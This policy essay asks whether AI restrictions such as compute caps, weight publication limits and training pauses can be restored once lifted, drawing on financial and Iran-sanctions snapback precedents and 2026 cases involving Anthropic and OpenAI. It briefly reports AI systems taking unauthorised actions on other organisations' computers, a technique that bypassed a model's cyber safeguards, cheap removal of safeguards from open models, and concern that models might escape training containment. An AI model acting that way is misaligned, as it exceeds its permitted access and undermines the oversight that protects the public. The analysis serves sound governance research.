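When the committee planned the first increase in the buffer in 2016, it also reduced an overlapping capital requirement to offset the rise. *With greater additional CCyB resilience comes lower Pillar 2A add-ons*, from the banks' trade association, UK Finance, describes a similar offset to the planned rise to 2%. These offsets probably softened the banks' resistance. A regulator that reimposes a compute cap might likewise drop some reporting duties that matter only for models above the cap.

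Another difficulty is that a relaxation may work only if people believe it will last. In June 2020, according to LexBlog (2020), the committee said it expected to keep the rate at 0% until at least March 2021, so no increase would take effect before March 2022. A bank that expected to need the capital again within months would have been reluctant to lend it. AI companies, too, will invest less after a relaxation if the regulator keeps reminding them that it can be reversed. Some of that caution would be welcome in AI, because a company that has spent less on its next model would lose less if the restrictions returned and would have less reason to fight them.

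### What an announcement does by itself

By the spring of 2013, the Fed was buying $85 billion of bonds a month to hold down long-term interest rates. On 22 May its chairman, Ben Bernanke, told a congressional committee that the Fed might slow the purchases at one of its next few meetings. In response, the interest rate on ten-year US government debt rose from about 2% to nearly 3% by early September, and investors pulled money out of countries such as India, Indonesia and Brazil, whose currencies fell sharply. Journalists called this reaction the taper tantrum. It happened before the Fed had reduced its purchases at all.

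Explaining the conditions did not help much. In June, Bernanke said that the purchases might end in mid-2014, when he expected unemployment to be around 7%, and interest rates rose further. In September the Fed surprised investors by continuing the purchases unchanged, partly because the higher rates threatened the recovery. The May announcement had therefore helped delay the exit it described. In December the Fed announced that it would cut its monthly purchases by $10 billion, and markets stayed calm.

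Announcing a measure can also have some of the measure's effect. In March 2020, the Fed said it would support corporate bonds, and in April it raised the limit to $750 billion. Companies' borrowing costs began to fall weeks before the Fed bought anything, and it eventually bought only about $14 billion. Congress then barred the Fed from reopening this programme, among others, so investors have less reason to expect the same help in the next crisis.

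If an AI regulator said in May that it might raise a compute cap in the autumn, companies would begin to order chips and hire staff. If the regulator then postponed the increase, they would have idle equipment and a strong reason to press for an early decision. The regulator can reduce this problem by saying little until it is nearly ready to raise the cap, as long as companies still have time to prepare safety tests. Hinting that a cap might return would be more dangerous, because developers would rush to finish training first. To prevent that, an order restoring the cap has to take effect when the regulator announces it.

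### A vote that a veto cannot block

In July 2015, Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The sanctions' supporters faced an obvious danger. If Iran cheated, putting UN sanctions back would normally take a new resolution of the Security Council, which needs nine of its fifteen votes and can be vetoed by any of the five permanent members. Russia or China could then protect Iran. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, solved this by changing the question on which the Council votes:

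1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it considers "significant non-performance" by another.
2. The Council then has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would continue the relief. If no member has proposed one after ten days, the Council's president has to.
3. If the resolution gets nine votes and no veto, the relief continues.
4. If it fails, the old sanctions return automatically when the 30 days are up.

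Britain, France or the United States could therefore each use a veto to bring the sanctions back, whereas under ordinary rules Russia alone could have blocked their return. Russia and China both voted for this procedure in Resolution 2231 (2015), which the Council adopted unanimously. They gave up their veto over the sanctions' return when it was only a possibility and Iran stood to gain from the deal. Governments that want a snapback for AI restrictions should probably demand it as a condition of the first relaxation, because that is when the restricted companies and states will most want something from them.

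The United States was the first to try to use the mechanism, sending the Council a notification in August 2020. It had left the nuclear deal in 2018 but argued that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen members did not accept that argument, and the UN did not restore the sanctions.

Britain, France and Germany (the "E3"), which were still in the deal, notified the Council on 28 August 2025 that Iran was in breach. On 19 September, the resolution to continue the relief got four votes, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan, with nine against and two abstentions (Mishra, 2025). It was five votes short, so no permanent member had to veto it. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the decision for six months failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September, thirty days after the notification.

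The E3's snapback power was due to expire on 18 October 2025, and because the procedure takes 30 days, they had to start it by mid-September or lose it. Without that deadline, they might have given negotiations more time. A snapback power for AI restrictions with an expiry date would put governments under the same pressure, and they might reimpose a cap on thin evidence just because they could not do so later.

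### What came back

The legal steps to restore sanctions on Iran were completed quickly. On 28 September, the UN reissued its list of people and companies whose assets governments must freeze, and the European Union soon passed the rules its members needed, according to Iran Watch (2025). Limits on arms deals and Iran's missile programme also returned.

Russia and China argued that the E3 had no right to use the procedure and had not followed it properly, and that every UN sanction on Iran had therefore ended for good on 18 October 2025. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) describes how they acted on that view in the committee that oversees the sanctions. The committee decides by consensus, so the two countries could block its reports, an American update to the sanctions list and the appointment of eight experts to monitor compliance. It held no meetings between September 2025 and early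 June 2026.

The experts' mandate also had to be renewed each year, by an ordinary resolution. On 17 September 2026, eleven members voted to renew it and Russia and China vetoed it, Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, reported. The different parts of the sanctions regime thus fared very differently:

| Part | What its return or survival required | Position by October 2026 |
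| --- | --- | --- |
| Asset freeze, arms and missile limits | No further vote | In force according to most Council members; Russia and China disagree |
| Sanctions list | No vote to reissue, consensus to update | Reissued, but without the American update |
| Oversight committee | No vote to revive, consensus to act | In existence, but largely blocked |
| Panel of experts | Consensus on its members and a yearly vote open to veto | Never appointed; mandate over |

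Resolution 2231 protected the sanctions from a veto but not the people who would monitor them, so the sanctions came back by default and the monitors, who needed fresh agreement, did not. An AI agreement with a snapback should therefore bring back the inspectors automatically along with the cap. Ideally, the members would already have approved these inspectors, and their mandate should last as long as the restriction does.

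It is harder to tell how far governments obey the restored sanctions, partly because no panel exists to report on it. By June 2026 the committee had received 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze. A government has little reason to request one unless it considers itself bound, so at least some were applying the rules. Russia and China responded to each request by repeating that they were not bound. A VOA editorial, which presents the US government's views, accuses Russia of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026 in breach of the sanctions. Britain said on 1 October that the measures "remain fully in force" and bind every UN member, according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026).

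The dispute also affected other Council business. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the Council had still not agreed on who would lead its committees that year. Supporters of the sanctions have since looked for ways around the veto. The United States wants a new monitoring body, and *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (Associated Press, 2026) mentions as a possible model the team that a group of countries set up after Russia ended UN monitoring of North Korea in 2024. Such a team can publish what its members know, but it cannot require Russia or China to open their records.

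The return of sanctions also did not restore knowledge of what Iran possesses. The UN's nuclear inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, three months before the snapback. Their last estimate was 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Bringing back the old rules did not remove the uranium Iran had already enriched. War broke out again in February 2026, which makes it impossible to isolate the sanctions' effect on Iran's behaviour.

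## Whether AI restrictions can be put back once lifted

The strongest objection to lifting AI restrictions in reversible steps is that an authority can restore a rule but can't undo what people built, learned or copied while it was off, as Iran's enriched uranium illustrates. This objection is close to decisive for published model weights, but weaker for compute caps. A cap could remain effective for perhaps one to five years after regulators first set it, depending mainly on how fast algorithms improve, though they would have to restore it well below its original level. The order in which regulators lift restrictions therefore matters at least as much as the wait between steps.

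### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett, who works at MIRI and helped write its draft treaty, lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they decided that they had to. They fall into four groups. Governments could lose track of AI chips, or lose trust in the devices that monitor them. Compute caps could lose their force, for instance because dangerous models need less compute. Someone could train or release a catastrophically dangerous model. Or restraint could become politically unworkable. Barnett also grades how hard each development would be to reverse:

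| Group | Reversible | Difficult | Almost impossible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Operators fool the monitoring devices | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | |
| Compute caps | | Developers spread training over many small sites; limits on research fail | Algorithms improve; new methods need far less training |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can survive without human help |
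| Politics | Companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between countries | |

A state that refuses to admit foreign inspectors can later decide to let them in. Barnett doubts that leaders would accept intrusive inspections today, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to them for nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

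Losing track of chips is harder to fix. A government with chips in secret data centres could still hand them over, though Barnett expects this to take a lot of political support. Smuggled chips are harder to recover because they may leave no sales records for investigators to follow.

Advances in algorithms are almost impossible to reverse, because no government can make researchers forget how to train a model with a tenth of the compute.

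The grades are Barnett's judgements, and he gives no rule for assigning them. He grades the loss of existing chips as difficult to reverse, yet writes that a wide spread of chips "might be effectively irreversible". The grades also don't account for the consequences of each development. He says eight of the other fourteen developments could directly cause someone to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Those eight include fooled monitoring devices and refused inspections, which he considers reversible. Engineers might repair a monitoring device within a week, but the repair would not remove a model trained in the meantime.

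Barnett also defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly. The term covers models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, models that could substantially help to build such a model, and models that someone could modify into either kind. A model could count just for being very good at AI research, though it might look harmless to the officials deciding whether to lift a cap.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

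If a developer trains such a model and later deletes it, rival governments would have to take the developer's word that no copies remain. Training spreads copies of the weights over many chips, and developers save further copies along the way. Even tamper-proof logs of the whole process would not prove that the weights are gone, because someone might reconstruct them from physical signals that the chips give off, such as their power use. The developer is best placed to do this because it has the hardware.

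*ZK-APEX* (2025) addresses a related problem and leaves the same gap. It presents a way to prove mathematically that a user's device has altered a model to forget particular data. It does not aim to prove that the device has erased the original model, and it describes secure deletion as a separate hard problem.

Unverified deletion is alarming partly because running a model takes much less equipment than training it. A user needs little more than enough chips to hold the weights in memory. The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, and sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the largest open models. By Scher and colleagues' figures, the same chips would take nearly eight years to perform the 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1. The owner of such a cluster could therefore run a copy of a model they could not realistically train,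 without any inspector noticing.

Publishing a model's weights removes most of the remaining control over it. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, notes that developers who publish weights cannot withdraw access or see how people use them. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) adds that people can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They can also strip the safeguards from a powerful model with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute.

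### What a restored cap would allow

While a cap is off, researchers keep finding ways to train models with less compute, and they still know those methods when the cap returns. If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, a cap of *C* operations restored *t* years after regulators first set it allows models as capable as *C* × *r*ᵗ operations would have produced at the start. At the rates Barnett collects, 3 to 60 times a year, the same cap restored two years after it was first set allows the equivalent of 9 to 3,600 times the original computation. To make the cap as strict as before, regulators have to lower it to *C* ÷ *r*ᵗ.

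The two ends of that range come from different methods. The low end is based on models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only the main phase of training. The high end comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes later phases. MIRI tracked how the least compute any model had used to reach each of several ability levels fell over time. The weighted average of the results is 60 times a year, and the median is 16. MIRI forecast about 20 times for the following year, with an 80% chance of between 2 and 200.

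Other recent estimates are lower. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the rate at about 9 times a year among the models with the best algorithms, with a range of 3 to 40. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with a range of 2 to 50, but warns that the writer might give a different guess on another day. The newest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is only about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5, but it relies mainly on the cost of running models rather than training them.

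For a cap that starts at 10²⁴ operations, the level in the draft treaty, these rates lead to very different results:

| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Gain over two years | Equally strict cap after two years | Time until the cap has to fall to 10²² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 6× | 1.6 × 10²³ | 5 years |
| Low end of Barnett's range | 3× | 9× | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4.2 years |
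| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9× | 81× | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 100× | 10²² | 2 years |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 256× | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 3,600× | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 years |

The last column matters because the draft treaty would let anyone do runs below 10²² operations without permission. Once the cap has to fall to that level, governments must either start inspecting small groups of chips or accept a looser cap. At 60 times a year, keeping the cap equally strict for two years would lower it to what sixteen H100s could compute in about five hours.

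These figures assume that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones, which is probably wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that a set of major improvements made training about 8 times more efficient at very small scales but an estimated 3,360 times more efficient at the scale of leading models. If so, a cap lowered by the full factor would be stricter than the original. The evidence is thin, though, because the larger estimate is extrapolated from experiments about 100,000 times smaller than the training runs of leading models.

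A cap may also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and confirm the biggest past improvements. That effect would stop while the cap was lifted. If regulators lifted a cap for two years, developers could also train large models during that time and use them to improve small ones after the cap came back. They could do this through distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a larger one. In one early case that Epoch AI describes, the small model kept 97% of the larger one's abilities with 3% of the compute. The restored cap might therefore be weaker than the table suggests, unless regulators also restricted distillation.

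Nobody knows the rate to within a factor of ten, so a snapback clause should probably specify how to set the restored cap rather than give a number. For example, an authorised laboratory could train models with 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations, using the best current methods, and see which matched the strongest models that developers could build when regulators first set the cap. Together, the three runs would use about a ninth as much computation as one run at 10²⁴ operations. The comparison would still be rough, because developers can train models to score well on tests without making them equally good at real work.

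Cheaper hardware also lets more people afford to break a cap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, that would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to under $7 million in two years.

More chips also leave less time to respond to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower initially gets about 81% of its progress by learning from the leader, so if the leader stopped, the follower would have less and less to learn and would need twelve months to catch up. If both countries paused while their stock of compute doubled every six months, a follower that secretly resumed after one year would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that resumed after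 two years would catch up in 5.7. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

Gan's numbers come from an invented scenario in which the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first once it restarts. The follower's temporary lead is dangerous only if the follower can do something important with it. But the calculation suggests that a scheme should allow less time for reinstating a restriction with every year that chips accumulate.

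### An order of lifting

Barnett doesn't say in what order governments should lift restrictions. His analysis suggests one, however, if regulators start with what they can take back and leave to the end what they can't:

| When | What regulators allow | What they can take back | What stays behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | Wider use of existing models on the developers' own servers | Access to the model | Harm already done, answers that users have saved, and businesses that rely on the model |
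| Later | Larger training runs in monitored data centres | Permission for the next run | The models already trained and what developers learned from them |
| Last | Publication of weights | Permission for the next release | Every downloaded copy |
| Last | Sale of chips to many small buyers | Permission for further sales, and some of the chips | Chips that nobody can find |

This order is an inference. Barnett's grades alone would seem to favour lifting chip controls first, since he considers losing track of chips only difficult to reverse and training a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. But a modest rise in a cap may not produce a dangerous model, and if it does, inspectors at least know which company has it. Losing track of chips weakens nearly every other restriction, because regulators can't enforce a cap on chips they can't find. Limits on research into better algorithms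 should also stay until late, for as long as governments can enforce them.

Even the first step may not be fully reversible, because a model's abilities can be copied while the public has access to it. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that, according to federal investigations, major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models for this purpose. Before a company reopens a powerful model to the public, a regulator could reasonably ask it to show that it can detect such harvesting.

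Leaving the publication of weights until last will be contentious. The blog post *Responsibility follows control* accepts that publication is effectively irreversible, but would block it only on extraordinary evidence and only if other rules could not prevent a serious danger in time. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of openness and would use a rigorous risk assessment to decide how openly a developer may release a model. One compromise would be to let companies publish a model once similarly capable open models are available, since another one adds little danger, and to hold back only the most capable models.

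That compromise gives foreign developers a lot of influence over the timetable. In September 2026, an American developer reported that the newest open model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Unless China had adopted the same rule, an American rule against publishing such models would have kept that ability from the public for about five months. The delay may still be worthwhile if defenders use it to repair vulnerable software.

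### Dependence and company influence

Restoring a restriction can become politically impossible while it is still technically feasible. As businesses, armed forces and ordinary people come to rely on AI, they have more to lose from limits on it. Investors who paid for data centres because they expected models to keep improving also have more to lose. Barnett rates this dependence as difficult to reverse, though he notes that job losses and misuse could turn the public in favour of limits.

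American telephone networks show how expensive acting late can be. In 2012, a congressional committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened the networks' security. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee expects Chinese AI models to be even harder to trace, because equipment stays where it is installed. Replacing a model can take months of work. The committee is arguing for action against Chinese suppliers, but a government that wanted to remove an American open model would face the same difficulty.

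Dependence also complicates the order in which restrictions are lifted. Allowing wider use of hosted models is technically the easiest relaxation to reverse, but it creates the largest group of people who would object to reversing it. Barnett would ideally have a new restriction stop only the development of stronger models and let people keep using existing ones. This would spare most users and much of the economy, and it suits a regulator who is worried about the next model. It doesn't help if the dangerous model is already in use, because the regulator then faces objections from all its users at once. Requiring companies to keep an older, safer model available as a replacement would reduce the disruption.

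AI companies will probably resist renewed restrictions. Barnett expects their leaders to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and to see enormous personal rewards in building it. He also fears that they will use their own AI systems to sway the public, and cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. He still rates company influence as reversible. That seems right over several years, since voters and legislators can turn against an industry. But a regulator who needs to restore a cap within weeks would have to contend with whatever influence the companies have at the time.

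### The case that reinstatement would still work

Barnett's paper, which appeared at a 2026 workshop on AI governance research, does not seem to have drawn a published rebuttal. The closest thing to an opposing view is Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is more hopeful about what governments can do by controlling compute alone.

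The argument is based on the small number of chip suppliers and large data centres. Lifting a compute cap for a year or two would not change that concentration, as long as regulators kept chips from scattering. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could therefore be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world. The coalition could plan for better algorithms by tightening its limits over time.

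Barnett accepts much of this. He writes that most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, and he presents the loss of control as something governments can prevent. He and Carlsmith differ mainly on how long a compute cap can work without limits on research. Barnett thinks governments would probably need such limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. Carlsmith thinks the difficulty of enforcing them threatens a pause of several decades but may well still allow one of a few years.

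Much of that disagreement depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. Carlsmith uses an older estimate, in which the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, or falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year. At that rate, a secret project with 1% of the leaders' compute would take about four and a half years to reach the level where the leaders stopped. If the factor were 10 a year, as Epoch AI guesses, it would take two years. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause, because fewer people would work on algorithms, with less compute for experiments. AI systems that do research could speed it up again. A government that restores a cap after a few years of unrestricted development would face more capable systems of this kind than one that had never lifted it.

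Policing algorithmic research would make the cap last longer, but Carlsmith considers the surveillance this would require "extremely scary", especially worldwide. A coalition that shares that view would have only the few years that chip controls can provide, though Carlsmith thinks those would be the most valuable years for alignment research.

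## Who decides that an AI restriction can be lifted, and on what evidence

Restoring a restriction recovers only part of what is lost by lifting it too early, so it matters a lot who decides to lift it and on what evidence. In 2026, whoever had imposed a restriction generally also decided when to end it, and published little beforehand about the conditions for doing so. The US government lifted its export controls on two Anthropic models after the company had dealt with one reported weakness. OpenAI twice stopped some of its own training and decided for itself when to resume. Finke has proposed firmer rules for an international agreement, but under his plan a government that wants the limits to end could end them by refusing to agree to anything.

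### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, for cyber defence. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either version. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

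According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic then tested several weaker models, some from other companies, and concluded that they could do what the researchers had got Fable 5 to do. If that is right, the controls kept foreigners from something they could already get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an interest in presenting the danger as small.

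Over the next two weeks, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. That percentage alone would be a poor condition for relaxing the restriction, because if each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The content that gets through matters more, and Anthropic maintains that it isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

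Researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The assessment is useful outside evidence, but if the old safeguards were already that strong, it does not explain why the government considered the controls necessary on 12 June but not on 30 June.

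The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, it let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it removed the controls on both models. The four days between the steps were too short to learn much from the first. Even after the controls ended, Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government over which other partners could have Mythos 5.

Anthropic made four commitments when it announced the lifting:

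- to give government testers earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models
- to tell officials quickly about significant ways around its safeguards, and to share its fixes so that they can test them
- to assign staff and computing power to joint security research
- to work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for the whole industry

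It isn't clear how far lifting the restriction depended on these four. Anthropic describes them as a mixture of work already under way and new proposals. All of them would also help the government judge the next model, which may have mattered more to it than the fix for this one.

Anthropic's announcement contains no test that the models had to pass before the controls could end. The company complains that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a newly discovered bypass, and it has begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They would score a bypass on how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easily someone else could find it. A government could use this standard to decide both when to impose restrictions and when to lift them. But it would want a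 say in setting the thresholds, because the restrictions would apply to the companies drafting the standard.

The announcement does not limit the government's power to bring the June controls back, and the main export control statute has no expiry date. The first order took effect immediately, so a second one probably could too. This makes the controls a good example of a reversible restriction. But the government has published no trigger for restoring them, so Anthropic's customers cannot tell what would cause another sudden loss of access, and the government has not committed itself to act if a worse weakness appears at an inconvenient time.

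### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which AI systems it was training, testing or using took unauthorised actions on other organisations' computers.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability. Its rules require strong safeguards for a model at that level during development as well as after release. OpenAI therefore began the first pause, stopping internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

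Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models. The pause had already ended by then, although the largest planned run was still on hold. The company did not reply to a question about when the slowdown had begun, the Shepparton News reported.

OpenAI stopped the riskiest activities immediately after the first incident, restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, and then decided project by project what could safely restart. It gave safety and alignment projects priority in moving to the more secure systems. The largest run would have to wait until smaller runs and tests had produced more evidence that the models behaved as intended. This is close to the stepwise approach, but OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough, and it had only stated an intention to involve outside organisations.

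Anthropic had also stopped its riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks over the summer, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The public found out on 1 September, after most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning had resumed.

OpenAI's second pause came in September. Condon reported that the company decided to stop on 25 September, hours after disclosing more incidents. But Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) later dated the resumption to 1 October, after 11 days, which puts the start on 20 September. As before, OpenAI made its own confidence in its safeguards the condition for resuming. It also expected to have to pause again as AI developed, a more realistic attitude to reinstating restrictions than most governments showed during the pandemic.

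On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally, this would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet make one as rigorous for AI.

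A Chinese report on the guidelines, by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the proposed procedure:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another employee writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
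4. If a priority alarm during training goes unanswered past a deadline, the run stops automatically. If someone finds a new problem that undermines the safety case, a plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect.

The fourth step is a real snapback, with a trigger and a default. It is also faster than anything a government or treaty body could manage. OpenAI's rules from August already expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm was false.

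OpenAI resumed training three days after publishing these guidelines, while it was still putting them into practice, so the decision can hardly have rested on the complete procedure. The specific evidence it later described concerned containment. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* and the passages quoted in Chinese media, it had tightened the barriers around its training systems, used its strongest models to search them for weaknesses, and fixed what they found. This is better evidence than a general statement of confidence because it comes from an attempt to find flaws in the safeguards, but it shows much less about whether the models would try to get out.

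The company also kept one restriction. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that OpenAI had barred internet access during the training of its leading models. OpenAI will keep the ban until it thinks its safeguards are good enough, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026). OpenAI therefore relaxed its restrictions by one step, and it will again judge when to take the next.

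The public learned about these restrictions at very different times:

| Restriction | Began | Start made public | Ended | End made public | Who judged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | At once | 30 June | 30 June | US government |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Not disclosed | 18 August | By 18 August | 18 August | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's pause in riskier training | Summer | 1 September | Mostly over by 1 September | 1 September | Anthropic |
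| OpenAI's second pause | 20 September | About 25 September | 1 October | 23 October | OpenAI |

For 22 days in October, OpenAI was training its most advanced models again after announcing that it had stopped, without disclosing that it had resumed. The company may have had good security reasons to wait, but nobody outside it could question the decision until it was disclosed. People noticed the export controls immediately because millions lost access to a product, but hardly anyone outside a company can tell whether it is training a model. Anyone drafting a training restriction therefore has to require disclosure explicitly, ideally before work resumes.

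### The slowdown that laboratory heads endorsed

In September, Amodei published an essay called *We must pace the frontier*, and the heads of rival laboratories endorsed a slowdown. Some of their staff also supported one. SmarterX reported in its account of OpenAI's August pause that more than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier".

This slowdown does not appear to have an agreed start or end. A pause starts when a company stops a particular run and ends when the run restarts. A slowdown has to be measured against some baseline, and without a limit that applies to all the companies, each can say that it is already moving more slowly than it otherwise would. OpenAI said in August that the pace depended on its confidence in safety, so the slowdown could end at different times for different companies, as each became confident.

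Governments did not set the missing limit. Condon reported that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that month to share information on AI dangers, but Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China.

OpenAI came closer to proposing an end condition in a post on 29 November by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis by the AI-assisted news site ai-today.org, the plan is for all developers to accept limits on how far their systems may exceed human abilities. To pass each successive threshold, a developer would first have to show that it had adequate safeguards. These requirements are relaxation conditions in Finke's sense, and the first would concern how well people can monitor what a model is doing.

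OpenAI proposes to judge when a model reaches a threshold partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. Unlike a compute cap, this threshold would not loosen much as algorithms improve, because a stronger model would normally predict text better and so reach the threshold sooner. However, reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI would also use other tests.

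The proposal does not specify where the first threshold lies or what a developer must do to pass it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026), a briefing from the same site, notes that the proposal also leaves open who would verify that a developer can spot risky behaviour. The company was still proposing shared rules at the end of November, which suggests that the September endorsements had not produced any.

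### Finke's four tests for a relaxation condition

Finke's July 2026 paper is about this missing part. He imagines an agreement between the NATO countries and China that limits the compute used to train a model. The United States is about seven months ahead of China, some countries outside the agreement could catch up, and the members cannot switch off one another's chips. They comply mainly because breaking the agreement would damage their reputations.

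The older treaties surveyed offer no model for ending an agreement that has achieved its purpose. Most only let a state leave, often by citing "extraordinary events" that endanger its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying that the treaty hindered its defence against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still do not recognise the withdrawal.

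A drafter could also write the treaty without saying how it ends. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can always end a treaty if all of them consent. A single party generally cannot leave unless the treaty implies a right to do so or circumstances have changed fundamentally. Finke thinks an outside country with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might count as such a change.

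He then proposes four tests for a relaxation condition:

- **Accuracy.** The condition should show whether the members have dealt with the dangers, even when people try to game it.
- **Verifiability.** It should be unambiguous whether the condition has been met, and all the members should trust the evidence.
- **Preservation of sovereignty.** A state whose view of the risks and benefits changes should have a plausible way out. Otherwise it may refuse to join, or cheat.
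- **Precedent.** States will have more confidence in a kind of condition that has worked before.

Accuracy and verifiability often conflict, because the things that matter most, such as progress in safety research, are hard to measure. Finke assumes that the members fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic benefits from it. On that basis he ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. His ratings are these:

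| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
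| A new body specifies the condition later | Not applicable | High | Not applicable | Medium |

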